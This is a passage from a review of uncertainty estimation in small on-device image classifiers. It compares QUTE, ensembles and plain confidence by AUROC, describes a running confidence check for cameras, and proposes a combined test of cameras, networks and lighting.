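Their own method, QUTE, keeps all the extra outputs at the end of the network, where they can be small. During training, each one receives weights from a temporary output at a different depth, so that their predictions differ. The temporary outputs are then removed, and the device averages the predictions from the remaining ones. For one CIFAR-10 network, QUTE added about 8,200 parameters, compared with 397,000 for the early-exit ensemble. On the larger board, it took 47% less time than an ordinary ensemble.

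The table gives AUROCs for separating right answers from three kinds of failure. The first column of results includes corrupted pictures.

| Method | CIFAR-10: wrong answers | CIFAR-10: house numbers | Handwritten digits: clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| QUTE | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

On CIFAR-10, plain confidence was almost as good as the methods that need more computing resources. It failed on digits, where an AUROC of 0.07 means that clothing nearly always got higher confidence than correctly labelled digits. The digit network had only four layers. Developers should therefore test a confidence threshold on some unrelated pictures before relying on it in such a small network.

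Ghanathe and Wilton also describe a check for cameras that run continuously. The device averages the confidence of its last 100 answers and raises an alarm if the average falls too low. This could reveal a fogged lens or a failed lamp with almost no extra computation, but it cannot help with a single photograph of a plate. It works only if confidence falls along with accuracy, and the small network's response to noise shows that this does not always happen.

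### Camera, network and light together

None of these studies varied the camera, the network and the lighting together. Brown and colleagues used good lighting and one network. Cidon and colleagues list lighting among questions for later work. Shin compared processors using stored pictures, while Ghanathe and Wilton used computer-generated damage. Baek and colleagues varied the light and the network in their dark-room tests, but used a single camera.

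Testing reduced precision and poor image quality separately may underestimate their combined effect, as separate tests would have done for noise and blur in the simulated phone photographs. For example, an 8-bit network might classify clean pictures well but a cheap camera's grainy ones badly.

A combined test could run every network on the same saved photographs, so comparing more networks would not require more of them. Five phones and four light levels would require 20 photographs of each scene. With 200 scenes, including some plates and other unlisted objects, that makes 4,000, fewer than Brown and colleagues took of their five drinking vessels.
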